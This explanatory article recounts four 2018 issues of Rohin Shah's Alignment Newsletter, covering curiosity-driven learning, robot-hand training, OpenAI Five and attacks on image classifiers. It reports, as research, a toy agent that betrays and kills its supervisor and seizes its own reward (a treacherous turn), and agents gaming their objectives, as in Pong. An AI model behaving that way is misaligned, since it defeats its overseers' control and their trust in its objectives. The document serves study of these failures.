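# The Alignment Newsletter in August 2018: Issues 18 to 21

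## The newsletter and its readers in the summer of 2018

The Alignment Newsletter is a digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and published it weekly. Four issues, #18 to #21, appeared in August 2018. Most of the AI systems in these issues play games, move robot hands or label images, and language models rarely come up.

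Much of the work in those issues uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer picks the reward as a stand-in for some goal, such as winning a game or turning a block. When the reward doesn't fully match the goal, the agent can score well by doing something nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The result is usually harmless and often funny in a video game, but alignment researchers worry about the same failure in systems capable enough to resist correction. They also worry about how to tell such a system what people want.

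According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah began his PhD in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs automatically), became convinced that building safe AI was important, and moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the start of his fourth year. The newsletter developed at CHAI during 2018. Shah sent the first issue on 9 April, with one test recipient on the list.

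### How Shah put an issue together

Each issue opens with highlights, the few items Shah thought most worth reading, and lists the rest under topic headings. In #18, technical alignment comes first, followed by near-term concerns, AI strategy and policy, AI capabilities, and news. A full entry summarizes the work and then gives Shah's view of it under the label "My opinion".

A short entry in #18 has a one-sentence summary and a longer response from Shah. It covers a small grid-based game that Michaël Trazzi wrote to illustrate the treacherous turn, the idea that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on its overseers once it is strong enough to win. Trazzi's agent starts with an inaccurate bow. Later it gets a bow that never misses, kills its supervisor and "wireheads", meaning that it takes control of its own reward. Shah liked having code that anyone can run, because it makes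 the worry concrete. But he wanted the agent to grow stronger gradually instead of being given a better weapon, and he assumed that it had learned over many rounds of play that betrayal works. He thought an agent that turned on its supervisor at the first opportunity would make the point much better, though he expected that to be hard to build with the machine learning of the time.

Shah also used his opinions to tell readers how much to trust him. After summarizing a post on counterfactuals in #18, he wrote that he didn't think he had understood it and gave no opinion on it. In #19 he called a survey of interpretability (methods for finding out why a model gives the answers it does) a useful taxonomy, said it lacked a few papers he had expected, and added that he did not work in the field. In #20 he admitted he had only skimmed the math in one paper.

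Many of the works listed had no summary or opinion. Of the 14 works in #18, seven have a summary and an opinion, one has only a summary, and six are bare links that give just the title and author. Nine of the 21 works in #19 are bare links, as are four of the eight in #20. A bare link did not imply a judgment of the work, and a later issue could return to it. #19 has only a bare link to a paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues on what attackers of image classifiers can realistically do, and credits Daniel Filan for the tip. In #28 the same paper was a highlight, and Dan H, who by then also wrote summaries for the newsletter, named it his favorite of the year.

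Shah found material through Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommends new preprints, as well as through tips from colleagues and posts on the forums he followed. He introduced #20 as a light issue. Arxiv Sanity usually had more than five papers for him, but on one of the two days he checked it that week, it had none.

Shah also read well outside alignment. Issue #19 covers the Android feature that finds addresses and dates in a text and links them to the right app. One neural network proposes pieces of text, an ordinary program removes the overlapping ones, and a second network classifies each remaining piece. Shah took this as an example of how advanced AI systems will look, with separate modules, some learned and some hand-written, passing information to one another. He left open whether the number of special tricks in the system meant that general intelligence was further off than it seemed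 or that it would rely on similar tricks.

#20 has a medical counterpart, a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its first network marks the signs of disease in the tissue of the eye and its second recommends a treatment from those marks, so a doctor can inspect the step in between. Shah thought this quite good as interpretability goes. He also named two costs. People had to label 877 segmented images by hand to train the first network, and the second can make no use of any visual cue that the labels leave out.

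Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, which lists each work's topic and issue, whether it was a highlight, who summarized it, and the text of the summary and opinion. The spreadsheet is the best way to look up a single item from August 2018 without reading the whole issue.

### The four August issues

Shah published the newsletter on Mondays. #18 and #20 appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, at 16:00 UTC (9 a.m. in Berkeley) on 6 and 20 August. #19 went up later in the day than usual, at 2:10 UTC on 14 August, which was still Monday evening in California. #21 followed around 27 August. LessWrong's estimated reading times are 10 minutes for #18, 13 for #19 and 6 for #20.

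The highlights of #18 were OpenAI's work on a robot hand that turns a block in its fingers, and a method by Joshua Achiam and colleagues for discovering skills without any reward. #19 led with matches between a human team and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. Shah also highlighted two papers, by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, on proving that a neural network will withstand attack. #20 had a single highlight, a study by Yuri Burda and colleagues of agents that learn from curiosity alone. In #21, under agent foundations, Shah summarized a post by the LessWrong user jessicata on games in which all players receive the same payoff. The last column of the table gives the highlights of the first three issues and, for #21, that post.

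| Issue | Date (2018) | Points | Comments | Featured work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #18 | 6 August | 17 | 0 | *Learning Dexterity*; *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* |
| #19 | 13 or 14 August | 18 | 0 | *OpenAI Five Benchmark: Results*; *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*; *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* |
| #20 | 20 August | 12 | 2 | *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* |
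| #21 | about 27 August | 25 | 0 | *Reducing collective rationality to individual optimization in common-payoff games using MCMC* |

The points are readers' votes on LessWrong as of late 2025, so they include any votes from the seven years in between. Both comments on #20 are about a contributor's name. The contributor, whom Shah had listed by username, asked him to use a real name in future, and someone who helped run the site offered to change the display name.

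### Where people read it

Readers could get an issue by email, on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum. The LessWrong posts for August link to the email edition. Shah also kept an index of all the issues on LessWrong, dated 1 August 2018. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), as the index was titled, offered an email signup form, an RSS feed and the spreadsheet of summaries. The Alignment Forum is a website for alignment researchers, and posts on it also appear on LessWrong. It was still in beta that summer and launched officially in the autumn, as Shah reported in #31.

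The newsletter had drawn a livelier response on LessWrong a month earlier. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), from 2 July, has 70 points and 12 comments. The site's moderators had curated it, meaning they selected it for wider attention. One commenter thanked Shah on behalf of people who are "rather time poor but trying to become more informed". Issues #15 and #16 each reached 42 points, #17 reached 32, and #18 dropped to 17.

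Little can be inferred from that drop. #14, straight after the curated issue, has only 14 points, and people who read the newsletter by email had little reason to go to LessWrong and vote. The August scores are also ordinary for technical writing on the site. Two of the posts that Shah linked that month, Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling* and Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I*, have 14 points each. jessicata's post on common-payoff games has 59 points and 12 comments, so some people on LessWrong were willing to discuss alignment research in August, but they did so under the original posts rather than under the newsletter.

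People outside the field were also hearing about Shah's newsletter. The day after #18 came out, the *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* (2018) recommended it in one sentence. That bulletin serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them count AI risk among the most important problems.

### After the summer

In August 2018 Shah still did nearly all the work on the newsletter himself. Summaries by other people began to appear in the autumn. By the first anniversary, in April 2019, the email list had 889 subscribers. Shah marked the anniversary with the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, in which he reviewed the newsletter's impact, asked what it should become and invited readers to fill in a three-minute survey. The post has 31 comments and 94 points on LessWrong, more points than any issue of the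 newsletter.

One reader there said that the newsletter "helps maintain my situational awareness of the AI alignment ecosystem". Another wanted more coverage of important older work, and suggested summarizing the state of a topic when a new paper on it appeared. Shah replied that he had recently begun to do this now and then. Like any weekly digest of new work, the August issues give newcomers very little help with the older papers they need to know to follow the new ones.

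By September 2019, everyone who helped with the newsletter had the option of pay, eight people were actively writing summaries, and new writers went through a formal application, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter*. Georg Arndt took over from Shah as publisher. Shah still wrote most of the content himself, even after he left Berkeley for a research job at DeepMind. The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, nearly three times the figure at its first anniversary. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

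By then the newsletter was no longer weekly. Shah titled #172 "Sorry for the long hiatus!". The next issue, #173, covered recent language models from DeepMind, including the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and its audio version came out on 21 July 2022. Issue #173 appears to have been the last, since Shah's index on LessWrong still ended with it in November 2025, as did MyPodcastData's episode list for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* in June 2026.

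## Reinforcement learning results in the August issues

Four of the six highlights in #18, #19 and #20 are reinforcement learning results, and people at OpenAI worked on all four. In two of them, the agent learns without any reward from the programmer. The programmer then doesn't have to write a good reward, but the agent still needs something to pursue, and pursuing it may not lead to behavior that anyone wants.

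### Learning from curiosity alone

An agent can only learn from a reward that it sometimes finds. In many games a player must get a long series of actions right before scoring, and an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random may never score. One remedy is a curiosity reward, which the agent computes for itself and which is high when it predicted the result of its action badly. Researchers had mostly added curiosity to the game's score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the highlight of #20, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone.

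At each step the agent sees an image x_t and takes an action a_t, and the game responds with a new image x_{t+1}. One network turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, written φ(x). A second network, f, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the features that actually follow:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

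Suppose there are only two features (the real networks had 512). The agent opens a door, and f predicts (0.5, 0.5) for what lies behind it. The actual features are (0.9, 0.2), so the prediction is off by 0.4 and 0.3, and the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. But f also learns, so once the agent has opened the door many times, f might predict (0.8, 0.2), and opening it again earns only 0.01. By then the agent can earn more by going somewhere f predicts less accurately.

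Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each game from the agent. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will score well, so telling it when it has died gives it information about the score. Without that signal, dying only changed what the agent saw on the screen. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict.

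Burda and colleagues mainly varied the choice of features. They wanted features that are compact (few numbers, without irrelevant detail), sufficient (nothing important lost) and stable (the same throughout training, so that f doesn't have to keep adjusting to changes in them). None of their four options clearly has all three properties.

| Features | Where they come from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
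|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | A network with random weights that never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | A network that learns to compress images and rebuild them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to work out the action from the images before and after it | Yes | Maybe | No |

The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated physics tasks and two 3D mazes. Pixels did badly in all of them. The autoencoder did fairly well but was unstable, so Burda and colleagues ran the full set of Atari games with only inverse-dynamics features and random features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse dynamics beat random features in only 55% of the games,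 even though the network that produces random features isn't trained.

### What the curious agents did

In some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score. In Breakout, for example, the remaining pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out, so an agent looking for things it can't predict collects points along the way. In Super Mario Bros., Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, and the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned something like walking.

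Shah summarized all this as "great performance", which is too generous. The agents failed to beat random play, a weak standard, in at least a quarter of the Atari games, and in some they did worse than random. Burda and colleagues point to Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where curiosity had little to do with the score or the agent explored poorly. Shah also counts the mazes as successes, but the maze agents in the reported results got an external reward for reaching the goal as well as their curiosity reward.

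Pong is the most interesting case for alignment. As training continued, the games got longer but the score levelled off, because the agent was maximizing bounces rather than points. When curious agents played both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator (the program that imitates the Atari console), which began cycling through background colors and stopped responding to the players. Anyone watching the early rallies could reasonably have concluded that the agents were learning to win.

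Shah was surprised by how well random features worked, since the prediction network had evidently learned to use an arbitrary encoding of the image and should have been able to do the same with pixels. Shah guessed that the random network helped mainly by reducing the image to fewer numbers, and that the method of reduction hardly mattered. This fits the paper reasonably well. Each frame is an 84-by-84 grayscale image, or 7,056 numbers, compared with 512 features, and Burda and colleagues suspect that small, irrelevant details dominate the errors when the network has to predict every pixel. Shah's summary also mentions that random features stay fixed during training. That may explain why they kept up with the learned features, but not why they beat pixels, which are just as stable.

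Shah was more skeptical about transfer. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros., moved them to another level, and compared them with agents that started there from scratch, again with curiosity as the only reward. Both kinds of features helped on level 1-2, which looks much like level 1-1. Only the inverse-dynamics features helped on level 1-3, where the colors change from day to night. Burda and colleagues concluded that learned features "appear to generalize better". Shah thought the effect looked very small on the graphs and wanted to see videos of the agents before agreeing. His caution was justified, because the difference between the two kinds of features shows up in only one of two pairs of levels, and the researchers called for more analysis across many more environments.

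### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of curiosity rewards is that the agent keeps being rewarded for outcomes it can't learn to predict. For example, suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button, and a single feature is 0 for one picture and 1 for the other. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so every press earns 0.25. That is as much as the agent got for opening the door the first time, and learning never reduces it. The same problem can occur without true randomness if the prediction network is too weak or the agent sees too little of its surroundings.

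Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the games, so they built a test for it. Their maze has nine rooms, and the agent starts in the room furthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only that reward did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically ended up reaching it every time. Learning slowed drastically when Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changes the channel.

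In #20 Shah overstated the result, writing that the agent learns to stand in front of the television and change the channel forever instead of solving the maze. Burda and colleagues report that, with enough training, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television. However, these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal. An agent driven only by curiosity would not have had that reason to leave the television.

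Shah was glad that Burda and colleagues acknowledged that curiosity does well only in environments that people have designed. A house-cleaning robot, he wrote, would meet many sources of uncertainty unrelated to cleaning and would need some specification of the task to stay focused on it. Burda and colleagues make the first point more cautiously, suggesting that game designers lay out levels to lead players onward, so seeking novelty often earns points too. They tested only environments that people had designed, so their experiments can't show how curiosity does in others. But the television experiment is good evidence for Shah's worry about the robot, and so is Pong, where the agent neglected the score even without noise to distract it.

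Burda and colleagues tried the obvious compromise of adding a small curiosity reward to the real score in five Atari games where points are rare. With curiosity given a weight of 0.01, the average score rose in four of the games, but the evidence is thin. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as happens when only one of three runs scores any points. The researchers had not tuned the mixture and included these results only for completeness.

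#20 also covers a paper by Helene Plisnier and colleagues in which a person advises an agent by giving a probability for each action. The program multiplies these by the agent's own probabilities to decide what to do. Shah liked the idea but was annoyed by the claim that the agent can learn to ignore bad advice. If the human gives every action but one a probability of zero, the agent has to take the remaining action. It can only learn to avoid situations where the advice is bad. Shah also objected to calling the test, a small grid world with five actions, a "complicated environment". He estimated that an agent acting at random would find the best route in about 5³ = 125 attempts.

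### Discovering skills without a reward

VALOR, one of the two highlights of #18, also does without an external reward, but it aims for variety instead of surprise. The goal is a set of simple behaviors, called options, that a later agent can combine to carry out a task. The program picks a number between 1 and K and gives it to the agent. After the agent has acted for a while, a second network, the decoder, predicts the number from the whole sequence of states. Both networks are trained to make the prediction correct, so the agent has to behave differently for each number. It could do this just by stopping in a different spot each time. To discourage that, the method keeps the decoder weak and rewards the agent for some randomness in its actions. In *Variational option discovery algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues also found that training is more stable if K starts small and grows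 whenever the decoder is predicting well.

An earlier method, *Diversity Is All You Need*, had the decoder predict the option from each individual state, which favors options like "go to this place". Because VALOR's decoder receives the whole sequence of states, the agent can also learn movements such as going around in a circle. The decoder could distinguish the options in every environment, but in the most complex one, a simulated toddler, the movements did not look natural. As in Pong, the agent did well on its objective, which in this case did not include natural movement. In a maze task, an agent that built on the learned options did about as well as one that trained from scratch. Shah found it "really refreshing" to see researchers report a negative result about their own method, and said it made him trust the rest of the paper much more, though he knew that others could exploit this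 instinct.

### A robot hand trained in simulation

The other highlight of #18 is Dactyl, OpenAI's system for controlling a robot hand, which turns a lettered block in its fingers until a randomly chosen letter faces up. OpenAI trained it entirely in simulation, where mistakes are harmless, and then ran it on a real hand. This transfer usually fails because no simulator matches the world exactly. OpenAI addressed the problem with domain randomization, varying whatever the programmers were unsure of, such as the friction between the block and the fingers, so that the system learned to handle a range of conditions. One network works out the block's position from three cameras, and another chooses the finger movements. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, training used 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs to simulate about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours.

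Shah called the result "pretty exciting", but he wished that OpenAI had compared the success rate in simulation with the rate on the real hand. Without that comparison, he couldn't tell how much of the gap between simulation and reality the randomization had closed. He mistakenly believed that OpenAI had not used reward shaping, which gives credit for partial progress. The system earned a small reward for every simulated movement that brought the block closer to its target.

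Shah was most interested in OpenAI's closing statement of its strategy. OpenAI had developed a learning algorithm called PPO, scaled it up to master a hard video game, and then applied the same approach to the real world. It planned to repeat this cycle at larger and larger scale on the way to general AI. In 2019, the hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI saw the method as a route to the widespread use of robots, but two outside roboticists, Dmitry Berenson and Leslie Kaelbling, were skeptical. "These are isolated tasks," Berenson told MIT Technology Review, in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

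### OpenAI Five against strong human players

The video game was Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Every player controls a hero with its own abilities, and the teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, learned by playing against itself. In an earlier issue, Shah described the method as "remarkably simple", consisting of PPO at a very large scale with a shaped reward and a few tricks for exploration.

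On 5 August 2018 the program played a best-of-three match in San Francisco against Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. Four of them had played professionally, and as a team they ranked above 99.95% of players. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program won the first two games and lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. An ordinary search program chose the heroes for the first two games. A pool of 18 heroes allows about 11 million pairings of two teams of five, and the neural networks could already estimate the chance of winning with each, so the search only had to find choices that led to good pairings. Shah reported that training had used 190 petaflop/s-days of computation, slightly less than AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

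Shah had underestimated OpenAI Five twice before and was pleased that the match fell within his expectations. After the first two games, he gave the humans about a 70% chance of winning the third. He thought the program had found a strategy that suits a computer. When a human hero teleported into the middle of the bots, a common tactic, one of them disabled him before he could cast his spell. But when Blitz turned invisible by standing still, the two bots chasing him left, whereas a human would have attacked the whole area. Shah guessed, with about 70% confidence, that professionals who handed control to the program whenever a fight was about to start would beat the program playing alone.

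He also disagreed with reports that the first two games weren't close. The program killed far more heroes, but the two teams were about equally rich for most of the early game, and Shah considered wealth and experience more important than kills. OpenAI considered all three games "very one-sided". OpenAI is probably the better judge, since it could follow the program's estimated chance of winning throughout, and Shah said he had never played Dota. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Shah noticed that the choice of heroes had a very strong effect on the estimated chance of winning, so a team could be well behind before it fell behind in wealth.

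Later that month the program lost two games to top players at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes the games as close and says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. The opponents were much better than those it played on 5 August, and a third party had chosen the heroes, so the program could no longer gain an advantage before play began. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. Even then, people had hand-written its reward function, some of its inputs and actions, and parts of its strategy.

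## Attacks on image classifiers in issues 18 and 19

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that the yearly number of papers about adversarial examples on Google Scholar rose from 11 in 2014 to 612 in 2017.

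In August, Shah linked three works about attacks on image classifiers. Issue 18 links to a paper that broke a recent defense, and issue 19 links to a critique of the field's assumptions, both without comment. Issue 19 also announces a contest in one sentence. Shah wrote far more about the two highlights in issue 19 on trying to prove a network safe from attack.

### The usual rules

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and is able to change. In 2018 most papers on defenses assumed that the attacker starts with an ordinary image x, whose correct label is y, and adds a change δ that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error, L, as large as possible:

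maximize L(x + δ, y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If ε is 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 100 can take any value from 84 to 116.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the allowed range, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, and pulls any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. It then repeats the last two steps. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "banana" for a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. PGD needs full access to the model, which researchers call the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't see inside the model, but in some versions can send it images and see its outputs.

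### A defense that failed a longer test

Adversarial training had the best record of any defense. Programmers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. The method had survived serious attempts to break it, but only on small images. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and added a refinement.

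A classifier gives every possible label a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model that an image and its attacked version have the same label. It doesn't teach the model that the two are more alike than any other two images with that label. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty for the difference between their logits. With m images in a batch, f for the network and x̃ for the attacked version of x, the model minimizes

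J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)‖²

where J is the usual loss from adversarial training and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model scores "cat" at 5 and "dog" at 1 for the original image, and at 3 and 2 for the attacked one. It gets both right, but it still pays a penalty of 2² + 1² = 5, times λ.

Kannan and colleagues reported that, with ε at 16, a model with ordinary training correctly labeled 0.7% of attacked ImageNet photographs, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training and 27.9% for ALP. These figures are for targeted white-box attacks of at most 10 steps. The team chose targeted attacks because an untargeted one can succeed by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog, a mistake that hardly matters.

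In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, linked in #18, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first ran the evaluation code that came with the models, raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At the same ε, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time and the correct label 0.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

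Engstrom and colleagues also plotted how the error changes around individual images. The ALP model's error surface was sometimes bumpier, and PGD, which follows the local slope, took longer to succeed. ALP had made the model slower to attack but no more robust, and a 10-step test can't distinguish between the two. A follow-up that October stated this diagnosis in its title, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018).

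Kannan and colleagues accepted the result, but privately told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in Kannan and colleagues' paper came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore applies only to the released models. The 27.9% is still only an upper limit, because Kannan and colleagues stopped their attack at 10 steps, and a better attack might lower the figure.

### Proofs instead of tests

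Shah began his summary of the two highlights on proofs by noting that stronger attacks usually break a new defense soon after it appears. A proof would cover every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has invented.

Raghunathan and colleagues worked with networks that have a single hidden layer. For each image, they calculate a limit on the damage that any allowed attack could do, which either guarantees that no attack will work or warns that one might. They also train the network to improve this limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they proved that no attack with an ε of about 26 could cause more than 35% errors. Dvijotham and colleagues can handle networks with more layers, trained in any way. They break the problem up by layer and add a penalty wherever the output of one layer fails to match the input of the next. Any set of penalties gives a valid limit,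 so a program can search for the tightest one. Shah noted that these limits were quite tight for an ε of 1 or 2 but useless by 10, where they allowed an error rate of 100%.

Shah was excited about both papers and could imagine someone proving that a neural network on a plane will never crash it, under a mostly realistic model of the world. But he didn't expect proofs to be the main reason for trusting an advanced AI. He thought it would be harder to work out what to prove and to state it formally, and called this opinion "probably-controversial". His concern applies even to image classifiers, because both papers prove results about changes of at most ε, and it was not clear that real attackers would stay within that limit.

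### Would a real attacker bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that real attackers mostly wouldn't limit themselves to imperceptible changes to an image. They sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
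| A given image with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image or video, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

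Gilmer and colleagues could think of attackers who would benefit from making a less noticeable change, but none whose attack would depend on it. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a border around the picture, so whoever streams it can alter the picture visibly. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

Papers on defenses often mentioned an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it would be easier to cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

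Even for an attacker who needs to stay hidden, ε is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary images, without altering them, until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make a model worse at ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack.

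They backed this up with an experiment on the best MNIST defense of the time, which nobody had broken within the limits it was designed for. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the model's accuracy dropped to zero. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, leaving it perfectly readable. Half the time, they found a mistake within six tries.

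Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the ALP paper, disagreed with some of it and used a footnote to defend research on small changes. He argued that if such research reveals something fundamental about neural networks, it is useful basic research and may help security later. The ALP paper had already called the ε limit a "simplified task" that suits benchmarks. Gilmer and colleagues answered that Goodfellow and others had introduced small changes as a toy problem in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones, and that so far it had not. A 2019 study by Daniel Kang and colleagues supports them. It found that training against one kind of small pixel change helped with other kinds, but did little against distortions such as artificial snow and sometimes made networks perform worse on them. This weakens the case for small changes as a first step toward security, though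 they may still be a good way to study how networks process images.

Goodfellow also thought that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. The paper's example is a graph from the ALP work, in which ALP is worth using if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. But that graph is based on a 10-step attack. Under the longer attacks by Engstrom and colleagues, the ALP model and an undefended model both had roughly 0% accuracy, so on those results ALP would not be worth using no matter how common attackers were.

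In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (October 2018), Dan H said the Gilmer paper was his favorite of the year because it "handily counteracts" alarming media coverage and publicity from research labs. He did see a use for invisible changes, such as altering photos on Facebook to defeat face detection. He also saw much of the work on small changes as a way to tackle a simpler problem before a realistic one, which is close to Goodfellow's view.

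Dan H credited the paper with inspiring more realistic contests, such as the one that *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) had announced in September. In that contest, a model has to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers can submit any image as long as a panel of people agrees unanimously on what it shows. Shah had praised the format in #24 for "actually answering the question we care about". He wasn't sure that proofs would help in this contest, because nobody can formally specify a human panel's judgment.

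### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

In one sentence in #19, Shah wrote that NIPS 2018, a large machine learning conference, would have a competition on adversarial examples for vision. According to the organizers' schedule, entries had opened on 2 July and would close on 1 November.

The contest had separate tracks for robust models, targeted attacks and untargeted attacks. Attackers could send a model up to 1,000 images for each image they were trying to alter, but they saw only the label it chose. In the previous year's contest they could not query the models, so they had to make images that would fool as many models as possible. Brendel and colleagues considered such attacks much easier to defend against. They also wanted attackers to be able to adapt to each defense, because a model can look robust just by obstructing the attacks that someone happened to try, as had just happened with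 ALP.

The contest's organizers measured how large a change had to be to fool each model, rather than using a fixed ε. They calculated the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For each image they used the smallest change that any of the top five attacks had found, and the model's score was the median of these sizes over all images. If the smallest changes for three images were 0.5, 1.2 and 3, the score would be 1.2. The images were 64 pixels square and belonged to 200 classes. To rule out some tricks, the organizers required each model to return the same answer whenever it received the same image, and they counted any image that made a model crash as a success for the attacker.

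*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that won the track for robust models, out of about 2,000 submissions. Fooling this model took changes 11.41% larger, on average, than fooling the runner-up. Rony and Hafemann report in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge* that they placed first in untargeted attacks and third in the other two tracks. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes the attack that came second in the targeted track and reports that more than 60 teams took part. Most of the winning models used some form of ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made against other models.

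These results rank the models but do not show that any of them was safe to use. The attackers still started from a given image and tried to change it as little as possible, so the contest did not address the main objection of Gilmer and colleagues.

In #44 Dan H pointed out that the winning method was very similar to ALP, which Zhang and colleagues had not cited. Both methods train the model to respond similarly to an image and its attacked version, but the winning method compares probabilities instead of logits, and it trains on the attacked version whose probabilities differ most from the original's. So pairing may have been a reasonable idea that Kannan and colleagues tested too weakly.

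### Later results

Plain adversarial training also worked better than the ALP paper had suggested. In issue #49 (2019), Dan H covered a model by Cihang Xie and colleagues that still had about 40% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16 after other groups had tried to break it. He attributed its robustness to plain adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues had reported 3.9% accuracy for that method, and he thought better training settings might explain the difference.

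Models without such training remained easy to fool. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on many captioned images, could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" to the apple. Shah reported in #143, in 2021, that rewording the labels CLIP chose from made such mistakes much rarer. Small pixel changes were harder to counter. Stanislav Fort raised CLIP's accuracy from 87% to 100% by putting a handwritten sticker with the correct answer on every test image, but still fooled it with changes too small to see.

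## Side effects, amplification and cooperation between agents

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so nobody gains by cheating. They can still do badly if each player only tries to improve its own choice.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are playing A, neither has a reason to switch alone, because their payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Both players would prefer B, but they would have to switch together.

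### Finding the best joint action by chance

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, described a way for players in a common-payoff game to reach the best outcome without anyone planning for the group. The post went up about 15 hours before #20, according to GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror. Shah summarized it the following week in #21.

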